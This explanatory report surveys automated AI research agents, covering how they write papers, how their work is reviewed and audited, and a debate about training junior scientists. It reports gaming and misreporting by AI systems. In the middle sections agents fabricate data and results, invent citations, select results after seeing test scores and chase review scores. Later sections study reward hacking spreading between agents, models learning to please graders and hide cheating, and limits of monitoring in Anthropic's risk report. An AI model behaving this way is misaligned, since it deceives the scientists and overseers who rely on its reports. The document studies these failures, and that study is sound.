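In one run, the system tested whether an image classifier relies less on shortcuts if some of its weights learn more slowly. A shortcut is a misleading clue, such as colour when most of the sevens in the training set happen to be red. The system built a set of coloured digits, fixed a crash, balanced the colours across the training and test sets, and added photographs of faces and birds. Finally, it varied details such as the length of a warm-up period. These are sensible steps, much like those a new doctoral student would take.

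To write the paper, the system fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots. It searches the literature for up to 20 rounds and has to justify each citation in writing. A model that can read images checks that the figures match their captions. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15.

### The automated reviewer

Experts can't read hundreds of machine-written papers, so Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer from o4-mini, another OpenAI model from 2025. The reviewer writes five separate reviews of a manuscript, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In a further call, o4-mini acts as the conference's area chair and combines the reviews into scores and a decision to accept or reject.

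The team tested it on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes all its decisions. For comparison with human reviewers, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees to see how often they agreed.

| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, papers of 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, papers of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
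| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives about 50%. The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because o4-mini can't have seen the decisions on them in training. On those papers, the automated reviewer and the human reviewers both score 66%.

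But they make opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and 20 of them deserve acceptance. At the rates for 2025, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 17 of the good papers and 42 of the others, so 29% of the papers it accepted would deserve acceptance. A human committee would accept about 10 good papers and 14 others, which raises the share to 41%. A lenient reviewer is therefore a particularly poor filter when most submissions are weak.

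Sakana AI stresses that its reviewer's F1 score is higher than the human committee's. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are correct with the share of good papers the reviewer accepts, and it depends heavily on the proportion of good papers in the set. Deciding on the ICLR papers by coin toss would score 0.47 or 0.48, almost the same as the human committee scored on a different set of papers. The comparison therefore means little, and Lu and colleagues concede that the two sets of submissions differ.

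### Newer models, higher scores

The team then ran the system with different language models at its core, from GPT-4 to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had the Automated Reviewer score the papers. Papers from newer models tended to score higher, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). The averages are rough because each comes from only three or six runs, but a trend this strong is very unlikely to be due to chance. Papers from the latest of these models came close to the borderline for acceptance at a conference workshop. Scores also rose when the system was allowed more experiments per paper.

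It is harder to say how much of the rise in scores reflects better science. Newer models also write better prose, and the team had checked the Automated Reviewer against decisions on human-written papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that rewording a paper can change an AI reviewer's score even when the content stays the same. Some of the improvement is surely real, since newer models write code that crashes less often, but the scores alone can't separate better science from better prose.

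### Three papers at a workshop

Lu and colleagues also submitted three AI-generated papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop at ICLR 2025 that collects interesting negative results in deep learning. ICLR's leaders, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board consented. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and, according to Sakana AI, higher than the scores of 55% of the human-written papers. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw every AI paper whatever the outcome. The other two fell short. Members of the team also reviewed the papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good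 enough for the main conference.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions and the main conference 32%. Three papers are too few to judge the system by. If each had a 70% chance of passing, like a typical workshop submission, there would be about a 22% chance that at most one passed, so the result doesn't establish that the papers were worse than average.

Team members also selected the three papers, picking the most promising outputs at each stage and checking that the idea fitted the workshop, that the code did what it was meant to do, and that the formatting was right. Nobody edited the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filter the system would still have produced the same three papers, but among others and at a greater total cost. Somebody who can read the code would still have had to find them. The choice of workshop may also have helped, because the successful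 paper reported a negative result, and a system whose ideas often don't work produces many negative results.

Lu and colleagues list naive ideas, wrongly implemented methods and inaccurate citations among the common failures. They expect fast progress because machine learning capabilities that start out poor have often become very good within a few years. They note one exception, that models have stayed confidently wrong for longer than many people expected. According to Kong and colleagues, end-to-end systems had still not consistently reached the standard of major conferences by June 2026.

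### Denario's division of labour

Denario, from October 2025, works in many more fields than The AI Scientist, which writes about only one. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) present 13 examples from astrophysics, biology, chemistry, medicine, neuroscience and other sciences, on subjects such as the asteroid belt, American fertility clinics and cognitive decline in Egyptian fruit bats. They describe Denario as an assistant and say that they don't aim to automate science, although it can go from a description of a dataset to a finished paper without help.

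Denario has six modules, which handle the idea, the literature, the methods, the analysis, the paper and the review. They pass their work on in text files, so a scientist can write any of them herself. For example, she can supply the idea and the plan and leave only the analysis to the agents.

One agent, called idea_maker, proposes five ideas, and another, called idea_hater, criticises them. Then idea_maker improves the best two, idea_hater criticises those, and idea_maker chooses one. This takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar. By default the two agents run on models from different companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, much as Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude. For the analysis, a planner and a plan reviewer agree on a plan, usually of three to eight steps. A control agent then gives each step to a specialist agent and records whether the step succeeded. When plans went through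 several rounds of review, they often became too complicated to be effective.

One of Denario's novelty checks can mistake an old idea for a new one if its literature search is poor. An agent searches Semantic Scholar, reads the abstracts it finds, and either decides whether the idea is new or searches again. If it has found nothing relevant after several rounds, it concludes that the idea is new. The design follows that of The AI Scientist, which mistook established techniques for novel ones in an independent 2025 evaluation that Liu and colleagues summarise.

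When Denario couldn't read its data, it sometimes made up a dataset and carried on, so the team now usually includes "Do not create dummy data" in the instructions. They also often had to rewrite the instructions several times before the papers improved, so a finished paper partly reflects the skill of whoever rewrote them.

Lu and colleagues relied mainly on an automated score, but Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues asked specialists in each field to score Denario's papers and write referee-style comments on their strengths and weaknesses. Villaescusa-Navarro's team thinks such a system can explore many possibilities superficially, and researchers can then study the promising ones in more depth. Denario's papers would then be more like leads for further research than contributions in themselves.

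### Checking one claim at a time

A paper can get a good overall score and still contain a wrong number. To find such errors, someone has to check each statement.

*Closing the Empirical Loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carried out three psychology studies of visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. The researchers supplied tasks that psychologists already trust. The system chose the hypotheses, wrote the protocols, analysed the data and wrote the manuscripts. It collected data online from 288 participants for the first study and reused them for the other two. Each project took about 17 hours of processing and $114, on top of about $4,500 to pay the participants.

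All three studies found little or no relationship. For instance, people with a more precise visual memory were not better at rotating shapes in their heads. The manuscript attributes this to the "reliability paradox": a task that produces a strong effect in nearly everyone leaves only small differences between people, so it is poorly suited to showing which abilities go together. If this explanation is right, we can learn little about the mind from the missing correlation. The system reached the explanation on its own, although an experienced psychologist might have thought of it before collecting data from 288 paid participants. Wehr and colleagues consider the system's reasoning and rigour comparable to those of experienced researchers, but see limitations in its conceptual nuance and theoretical interpretation.

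Kosmos, an earlier system, alternates between analysing data and searching the literature, sometimes over as many as 200 agent runs. Specialists checked its reports in finer detail, marking each statement in a sample as supported or refuted (*Kosmos*, 2025). The sample included statements about data analysis, literature review and interpretation. When an unclear statement left a specialist unsure, the team clarified it or added information and asked again. The specialists rated 79.4% of the statements accurate, according to *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*.

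If a conclusion depends on five statements, and each has an independent 79.4% chance of being true, all five are true only 32% of the time. This is a rough guide, because real errors are not independent. The three types of statement also need different checks. Anyone can rerun an analysis or open a cited paper, but judging an interpretation takes knowledge of the field, so a scientist with limited time should probably use it to check interpretations.

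*YouRA* (2026) sorts faults in machine-learning papers by type, comparing a new system of that name with the second version of The AI Scientist and with MLR-Agent. A program flagged suspected faults in the systems' papers, and people then checked 270 of the flags.

| Suspected fault | Flags checked | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Method described but not carried out as stated | 102 | 90% |
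| Faked experimental results | 85 | 75% |
| Mathematical errors | 21 | 71% |
| Citations of papers that don't exist | 62 | 52% |

These percentages measure how reliable the program's accusations are, not how common each fault is. Nearly half of the citations it flagged as invented turned out not to be, so an automated auditor needs checking too. The human auditors agreed with each other on 77% of a smaller set of 90. *YouRA* also reports that two automated analysers both classed 27 of 30 YouRA papers as based on real data, compared with 17 of 30 for The AI Scientist and 11 of 30 for MLR-Agent. The makers of the winning system designed this comparison, and the same is true of *ScientistOne* (2026), an audit of 75 automated papers. Every rival system in that audit wrote papers with gaps between claims and evidence. Some papers had fictional methods sections, and up to 21% of references were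 invented.

Human-written papers also contain errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a check of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found that about half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic. These mismatches are usually slips, however, unlike descriptions of experiments that never took place. A fair comparison would have auditors check human and automated papers from the same field without knowing which is which.

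### OpenAI's count of delegated tasks

Another way to measure research agents is to count completed tasks instead of papers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports.

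These figures include failures, which the accounts by individual scientists mostly leave out. They also come from real work and from much newer models than those in the workshop trial. But the researchers chose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed over the period. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates ranging from 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 25% for those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. If a laboratory delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the total, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents had not improved.

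Better agents probably still account for much of the rise, because the rate went up in both time bands and the models improved a great deal between March and October. The task lengths are also estimates. Many people would also call monitoring a training run routine research work, while serving code has to run fast and fit into a large existing system.

According to The Rundown AI, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But in interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher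 had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Anthropic uses a different measure, so the two companies' percentages are not comparable. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings. Neither company's percentage measures whether a finished task resulted in a discovery.

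### Passing review, being correct and being worth knowing

Most of these trials measure whether someone was satisfied with a paper or a task. In a careful example, *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five papers by an AI system and 15 by people, without knowing which were which. They rated novelty, coherence, coverage, clarity and reproducibility, which here meant giving enough detail about the methods. None of the five scales measured whether the results were true, and the experts could hardly have judged that from the text.

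A paper can pass review without being correct. Liu and colleagues describe the BadScientist experiment, in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave a passing score. A correct paper can also have little value, for example if it proves a theorem that Lean certifies but no mathematician would use. Worthwhile work can also fail review. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals that Liu and colleagues cite, human reviewers were more likely to fund proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. People are not reliable judges of novel work either, since in another experiment they gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

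Liu and colleagues use game theory to model how the gap between passing review and scientific value could sustain itself. Let x be the share of authors who write whatever is most likely to be accepted, instead of exploring, and let y be the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. Writing for acceptance gives an author an advantage of α + βy, and a superficial review gives a reviewer an advantage of γ + κx. If β is positive, authors gain more from writing for acceptance when more reviews are superficial. If κ is positive, reviewers gain more from superficial reviews when more authors write for acceptance, because the volume of such papers makes careful reviewing more of a burden.

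When α and γ are negative but α + β and γ + κ are positive, the community can settle in either of two stable states. In the first, authors explore and reviewers read carefully. In the second, authors write for acceptance and reviewers skim. Nobody in either state gains by changing alone. The tipping points are y = −α/β for authors and x = −γ/κ for reviewers. Agents that make papers easier to produce raise α, which lowers the tipping point for authors. Because its inputs are illustrative, the model can show how a field could get stuck in the second state, but not how close any field is to that. Careful audits and rewards for good reviewing could move a field back to the first state.

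Selecting the best of many outputs affects the three measures differently. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and its owner submits the one with the highest review score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. How much more correct it is depends on r, the correlation between score and correctness:

expected gain in correctness = r × gain in score

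If the correlation between score and correctness is 0.4, the highest-scoring paper is on average one standard deviation more correct than a typical paper from the system. If the correlation between score and importance is only 0.1, that paper is on average a quarter of a standard deviation more important. If reviewers dislike unusual work, the correlation with importance is negative, and the highest-scoring paper is likely to be less important than the average paper. These correlations are invented, but as long as they are below 1, selection raises the score more than the quality it is meant to measure.

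The same thing can happen inside a single paper. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of data that contain no real effect and uses the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant. Reporting only that one makes the paper easier to publish but less correct. Tree search carries a similar risk, because it keeps the experiments that performed best, and some of them did well only by luck. The AI Scientist can repeat an experiment with different random numbers, which helps to expose luck in the training of a model. Exposing a result that depends on a quirk in the dataset requires testing the selected experiment on data that weren't used to select it. The risk also makes it harder to interpret the finding that more experiments per paper led to higher scores, because a bigger search produces more lucky results to choose from.

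Kong and colleagues describe two automated research systems, FARS and ARIS. FARS ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers. ARIS raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight by repeatedly reviewing and revising it. ARIS also dropped claims it couldn't support, so the draft may well have become more correct, but the higher score alone doesn't prove it.

Selecting from many attempts is much more useful when the test is reliable. If an agent makes a thousand attempts at a proof and Lean accepts one, the 999 failures waste only computing time, and the accepted proof is still correct. Schwartz's 30-digit comparison works in much the same way for integrals. Neither test measures which result is most worth having, though. The team that filtered The AI Scientist's papers checked the topic, the code and the formatting, and wasn't looking for the most valuable result either.

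## Tests of whether research agents behave as expected

A scientist who hands a project to an agent relies on it to behave sensibly at the steps nobody checks. Researchers can test this by giving an agent a chance to do bad science and recording whether it does. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two end-to-end systems this way, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. Both systems ran on models that are now well out of date, and the team had to replace one default model because Anthropic had already deprecated it.

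Luo and colleagues invented a task whose answers no model could remember from its training. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule sorts the strings into "accept" and "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. As usual in machine learning, the examples came in three sets. The program learns from the training set, and the researcher compares versions of it on the validation set. The test set should be used only at the end, to get an unbiased final score.

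### Four chances to do bad science

A benchmark is a shared dataset on which researchers compare methods, and choosing easy benchmarks makes a method look good. The team asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, which had random names and were listed in a new order for every run. In some runs, the list also showed the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. When The AI Scientist saw no previous scores, it chose about evenly from all levels of difficulty. When it saw them, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, up from 18%. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list.

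Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches a program before the final test and inflates its score. To catch it, the team secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, so anything higher would be suspicious. Neither system accessed the test set early. But The AI Scientist scored above these limits in five of 20 runs, three times with a perfect score, because it had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs. Neither of the two resulting papers mentioned this, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left it out too.

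Misuse of metrics means reporting whichever measure of success makes the method look best. The team defined two equally reasonable measures, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours, and mislabelled test examples so that one measure came out lower. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted measures nobody had asked for. These errors are careless, but they don't show a pattern of choosing the more flattering measure.

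The fourth fault, selection after seeing the results, was the clearest. Both systems run many experiments and have a language model choose which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from a project, ranked them by their training and validation scores, and had each system choose one. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored the test scores, as it should, would have made the same choice.

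| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82% |
| Best on training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, original test scores | 1% | 0% |
| Worst on training and validation, reversed test scores | 10% | 49% |

When the scores were reversed, The AI Scientist still picked, about half the time, the experiment that was worst on everything except the test set. This is partly because the scaffold shows the test scores to the model that makes the choice, and a designer could hide them until the end. The other faults are harder to foresee. A scientist might guess that an agent would favour easy datasets, but probably not that its conclusions would depend on the order of a list.

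### Fifty runs of a useless method

An invented example shows how much selection can distort a result. Suppose an agent tries 50 versions of a method on a test set of 200 strings, half of which the rule accepts. The method is useless, so every version is just guessing and should score about 50%. Luck spreads the scores around that value with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

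The best of 50 such scores is on average 58%, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the paper reports only that run, a careful reader can calculate that a guessing program would score that high only about once in 70 tries, and will conclude that the method works. But the agent had 50 tries, which gave it about an even chance of scoring that high at least once.

On 200 new strings, the winning version would score about 50% again. The agent would also have got an unbiased score by choosing the winner on the validation set and using the test set only once. A bigger test set also helps, because with 10,000 strings the gain from luck shrinks to about one percentage point. But many sciences can't collect 10,000 samples, and a medical researcher with 200 patients has no second set to test on.

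### Reading the paper and reading the logs

The other 49 runs would show up in the agent's logs but not in that paper. To measure how much this matters, Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, audit 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, paper with logs and code |
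|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70% |
| All four | 51% | 74% |

With only the papers, the auditor's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the logs and code as well, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects, but also 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten had a fault, more than three quarters of the projects it flagged would be sound. A person can use an audit like this to decide where to look for faults, but still has to check whether they are real.

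The team planted some of the faults by hand, including the data leakage, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A current model would presumably make better use of the logs, but it could do little more with the paper alone, because no reader can find a run that the paper leaves out. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every paper that an automated system writes, which seems a modest demand because the system produces both anyway.

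### What the builders of Jr. AI Scientist found

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, object that Luo's team studied early systems without modern coding agents. They built their own system at the University of Tokyo using Claude Code and presented it in November 2025. It starts with a published paper and its code, chosen by a human mentor, as a new student often does. The system identifies the paper's limitations, proposes an improvement, experiments until the new version beats the old one, and writes up the result. An AI reviewer gave its papers 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for three earlier systems.

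The same team reports that, during development, it had trouble getting the system to cite papers properly and interpret its results correctly, and trouble detecting fabricated descriptions in the text. It also warns of review-score hacking, a form of reward hacking in which a paper's score rises without the research improving. The list is credible because developers have little reason to invent faults in their own system, but users can't tell from it how often to expect each problem.

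The design deals with part of the problem because the coding agent can write programs but can't run them. Separate software runs them and collects the results, which should make it harder to report an experiment that never took place. However, the system may try up to 50 changes and stops at the first working one that beats the original method. This is much like the 50 runs of the useless method, so some of the selected change's advantage may be luck.

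Other systems also invent results. Emami and colleagues saw this in an experiment with GPT-5-mini, where the agent tended to make assumptions when it lacked something it needed. When they ordered it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions in ten tasks and got an automatic reply each time telling it to carry on. Its average score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. Kong and colleagues conclude that even the leading models fabricate results under pressure and that more automation can hide failures without removing them.

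### How cheating spreads between agents

Research agents often work in groups, where they may behave differently than they do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions before collecting the data. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed because it demanded a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and told an agent that couldn't complete the task to stop and explain why. An honest agent would therefore fail the test or report it, since passing it required cheating.

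When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every experiment used the same model and the same rule against cheating.

Detecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and also that the record shows them a method that passes. The results support both explanations, since the audit label greatly reduced copying but rejected cheats still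 spread.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, under which code that passes the visible tests counts as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases with that sentence, while agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 without it. A scientist who tells an agent that a figure is acceptable once the curve fits the data may invite the same behaviour.

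Timing also mattered for warnings. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no labels, but 82% did if the cheat was already accepted in the record. Vaid then planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds without warnings, but only to 12% when honest agents posted them. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others did so 2% of the time.

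The obvious danger for a group of research agents is the shared notes file. If one agent marks a check as done when it isn't, the others may treat that as the standard. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Schwartz's 30-digit comparison is such a test. The ecologist with the dry loggers had only one, her own memory of the streams.

Starting again with a fresh agent may also help. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. It is not yet known whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

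These are experiments on programming, each with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That doesn't settle which company's models to trust, because in another 2026 study, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The 94% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular laboratory. There is better support for the more general finding that an agent's honesty when alone is a weak guide to its honesty in a group, because it held for every OpenAI model in the study.

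### How training can teach a model to please its grader

Part of the reason may be how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely, whether or not that behavior produces the good work the developer wants.

Suppose the task is to fit a curve and the grader checks how well the curve agrees with the data. An honest model and a model that aims only for the grader's approval will both get full marks when an honest fit looks good. When an honest fit looks bad, only the honest model loses marks, so training favours the model that aims for approval. Claude's smoothed uncertainty plot, which fooled Schwartz at first, is the kind of thing one would expect from such a model, although nobody has shown that this kind of training was the cause.

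Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The two kinds act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer values, so the team made models believe that these differed. It trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team chose this over the simpler method of stating it in the instructions because a capable model might have recognised a test and behaved accordingly.

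Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and completing the work. The team ran this test on an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
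| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the behaviour of the earlier version of o3 by 16 percentage points and that of the later version by 78. The direction of the change is more informative than the numbers, because o3 dates from 2025 and these versions had received no safety training. The tendency grew more on some tasks than on others. Højmark and colleagues expect it to increase in future models, since companies are doing much more of this kind of training.

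Such a model is hard to supervise because it behaves best when it predicts that someone will check its work. If a scientist visibly checks an agent's first ten results and finds them all correct, she learns less about whether the eleventh is correct than she would if an honest student had produced them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Scientists who use a closed model depend partly on what its provider publishes about it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims the company didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

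METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

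The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. In November, with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

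A model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still fake an error bar, so a laboratory can learn little about its own results from these verdicts. METR's reasoning is more relevant. If a model is safe mostly because of what it can't do, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and a scientist's good experience with last year's agent is weaker evidence about its successor than she might think. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its argument, that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

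### Human researchers also err and cheat

A defender of research agents can correctly reply that people do all of this too. Scientists were selecting results after the fact long before agents did, and mismatched p-values are common in psychology. Emami and colleagues cite a count of 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 that contained a total of 100 invented references. A language model probably invented most of those, but the human authors evidently didn't look them up.

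So it would be unreasonable to demand that agents be faultless. In one respect they are easier to supervise than people, because an agent can leave a complete log and will repeat an analysis on request. Nobody can replay the month a student spent cleaning data. The reply is weaker on three other points.

One problem is that agents can write papers faster than specialists can check them. The automated system FARS finished a paper every 2.3 hours. If checking a paper properly takes a working day, one specialist would need about five months to check all 100 of its papers. Even if agents made as many mistakes per paper as people do, far more mistakes would get through, because the number of specialists hasn't grown. Agents can do some of the checking, as the models did for each other in Schwartz's project, but only where their errors differ.

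That leads to the second problem. Two students who learned from different supervisors tend to make different mistakes, whereas a thousand laboratories using the same model may all make the same one. Let n be the number of laboratories that study a question and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If their results are equally precise, averaging them gives as much information as this number of independent laboratories would:

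n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ, the correlation between laboratories' errors, is zero, 20 laboratories count as 20 independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, they count as about three, and adding more laboratories would never raise the total above 3.3. The 0.3 is invented, and human scientists also share textbooks, software and fashions, so their ρ isn't zero either. But there are signs that ρ could be high for agents. All three of Schwartz's models, from three companies, missed the same terms, and Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in four runs out of five. Replication, the usual remedy for a wrong result, works badly when the laboratories repeating the work make the same error. However, a shared error is easier to fix once somebody has found it, because one correction to the model or scaffold can reach every user.

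A researcher who fakes data can lose her job and reputation, which presumably keeps some people honest. Since an agent has neither, the nearest thing to punishment is further training, and Vaid cites work in which penalties taught models to conceal their cheating. The responsibility therefore falls on the scientist who signs the paper, as Schwartz did after checking every step. A scientist who signs a hundred papers in a week can't check them all that carefully. Emami and colleagues suggest studying whether people can remain accountable if they are involved only in the most important decisions, which would require knowing in advance which decisions those are.

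## Arguments and economic models about the training of juniors

Astrophysicists have debated whether students should still get projects that agents can now do, mostly treating this as a question about what research is for. Economists have asked the narrower question of whether anyone will still have a reason to train juniors once machines can do juniors' work.

### The Denario seminar and Hogg's reply

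In September 2025 a guest speaker at New York University's physics department ran Denario while he talked. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) reports that finished papers kept appearing on the screen behind him, some goofy and some plausible. He told his audience, mostly graduate students, that science no longer needed graduate students, because an AI could find within an hour what would take a young scientist months. The remark annoyed Matthew Daunt, a seventh-year doctoral student, who thought even the best of the papers had little scientific use. He told David Hogg, a computational astrophysicist, "I'm not cattle" in a meeting straight after the talk.

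The incident led Hogg to think about what students are for. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, a white paper from February, Hogg (2026) assumes that language models will become as good as people at analysing data, and asks why people would still do astrophysics.

Hogg starts from Kant's principle that people are always ends and never merely means. He argues that a professor should employ a student because the student will benefit from the work, and not only because the work needs doing. So it bothers him to hear that a model does some task "better than a graduate student". Nobody minds that a calculator beats a seventh grader at long division, since seventh graders have little reason to do long division once they understand it. But he thinks doctoral students should write code, read papers and plot results.

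Hogg also argues that people can learn astrophysics only by doing it. Reading, taking classes and repeating known measurements are not enough, because part of the skill is planning something new and working out how it relates to published work. On this view, a department couldn't replace real projects with exercises and still train scientists equally well.

His next premise is that astrophysics has no "clinical value", meaning that no practical application would fail if its results were wrong, whereas a drug may fail if the biology behind it is wrong. For example, nothing fails if the universe turns out to be 13.79 billion years old rather than 13.77 billion. He makes an exception for the search for asteroids that could hit the Earth. He therefore thinks that no short-term result in the field matters more than the people who work on it.

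Hogg goes further and claims that astrophysicists don't do the work to find out the answers. He argues that anyone who can get a doctorate in the subject could earn enough elsewhere to pay several astrophysicists, who would reach the answers sooner. Since hardly anyone does this, he concludes that astrophysicists want to do astrophysics more than they want to know the results. This conclusion is too strong as it stands, because people who enjoy their work can also care how it turns out. The argument also covers only the motives of astrophysicists, and the taxpayers who fund the telescopes may well want the answers.

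### Let-them-cook and ban-and-punish

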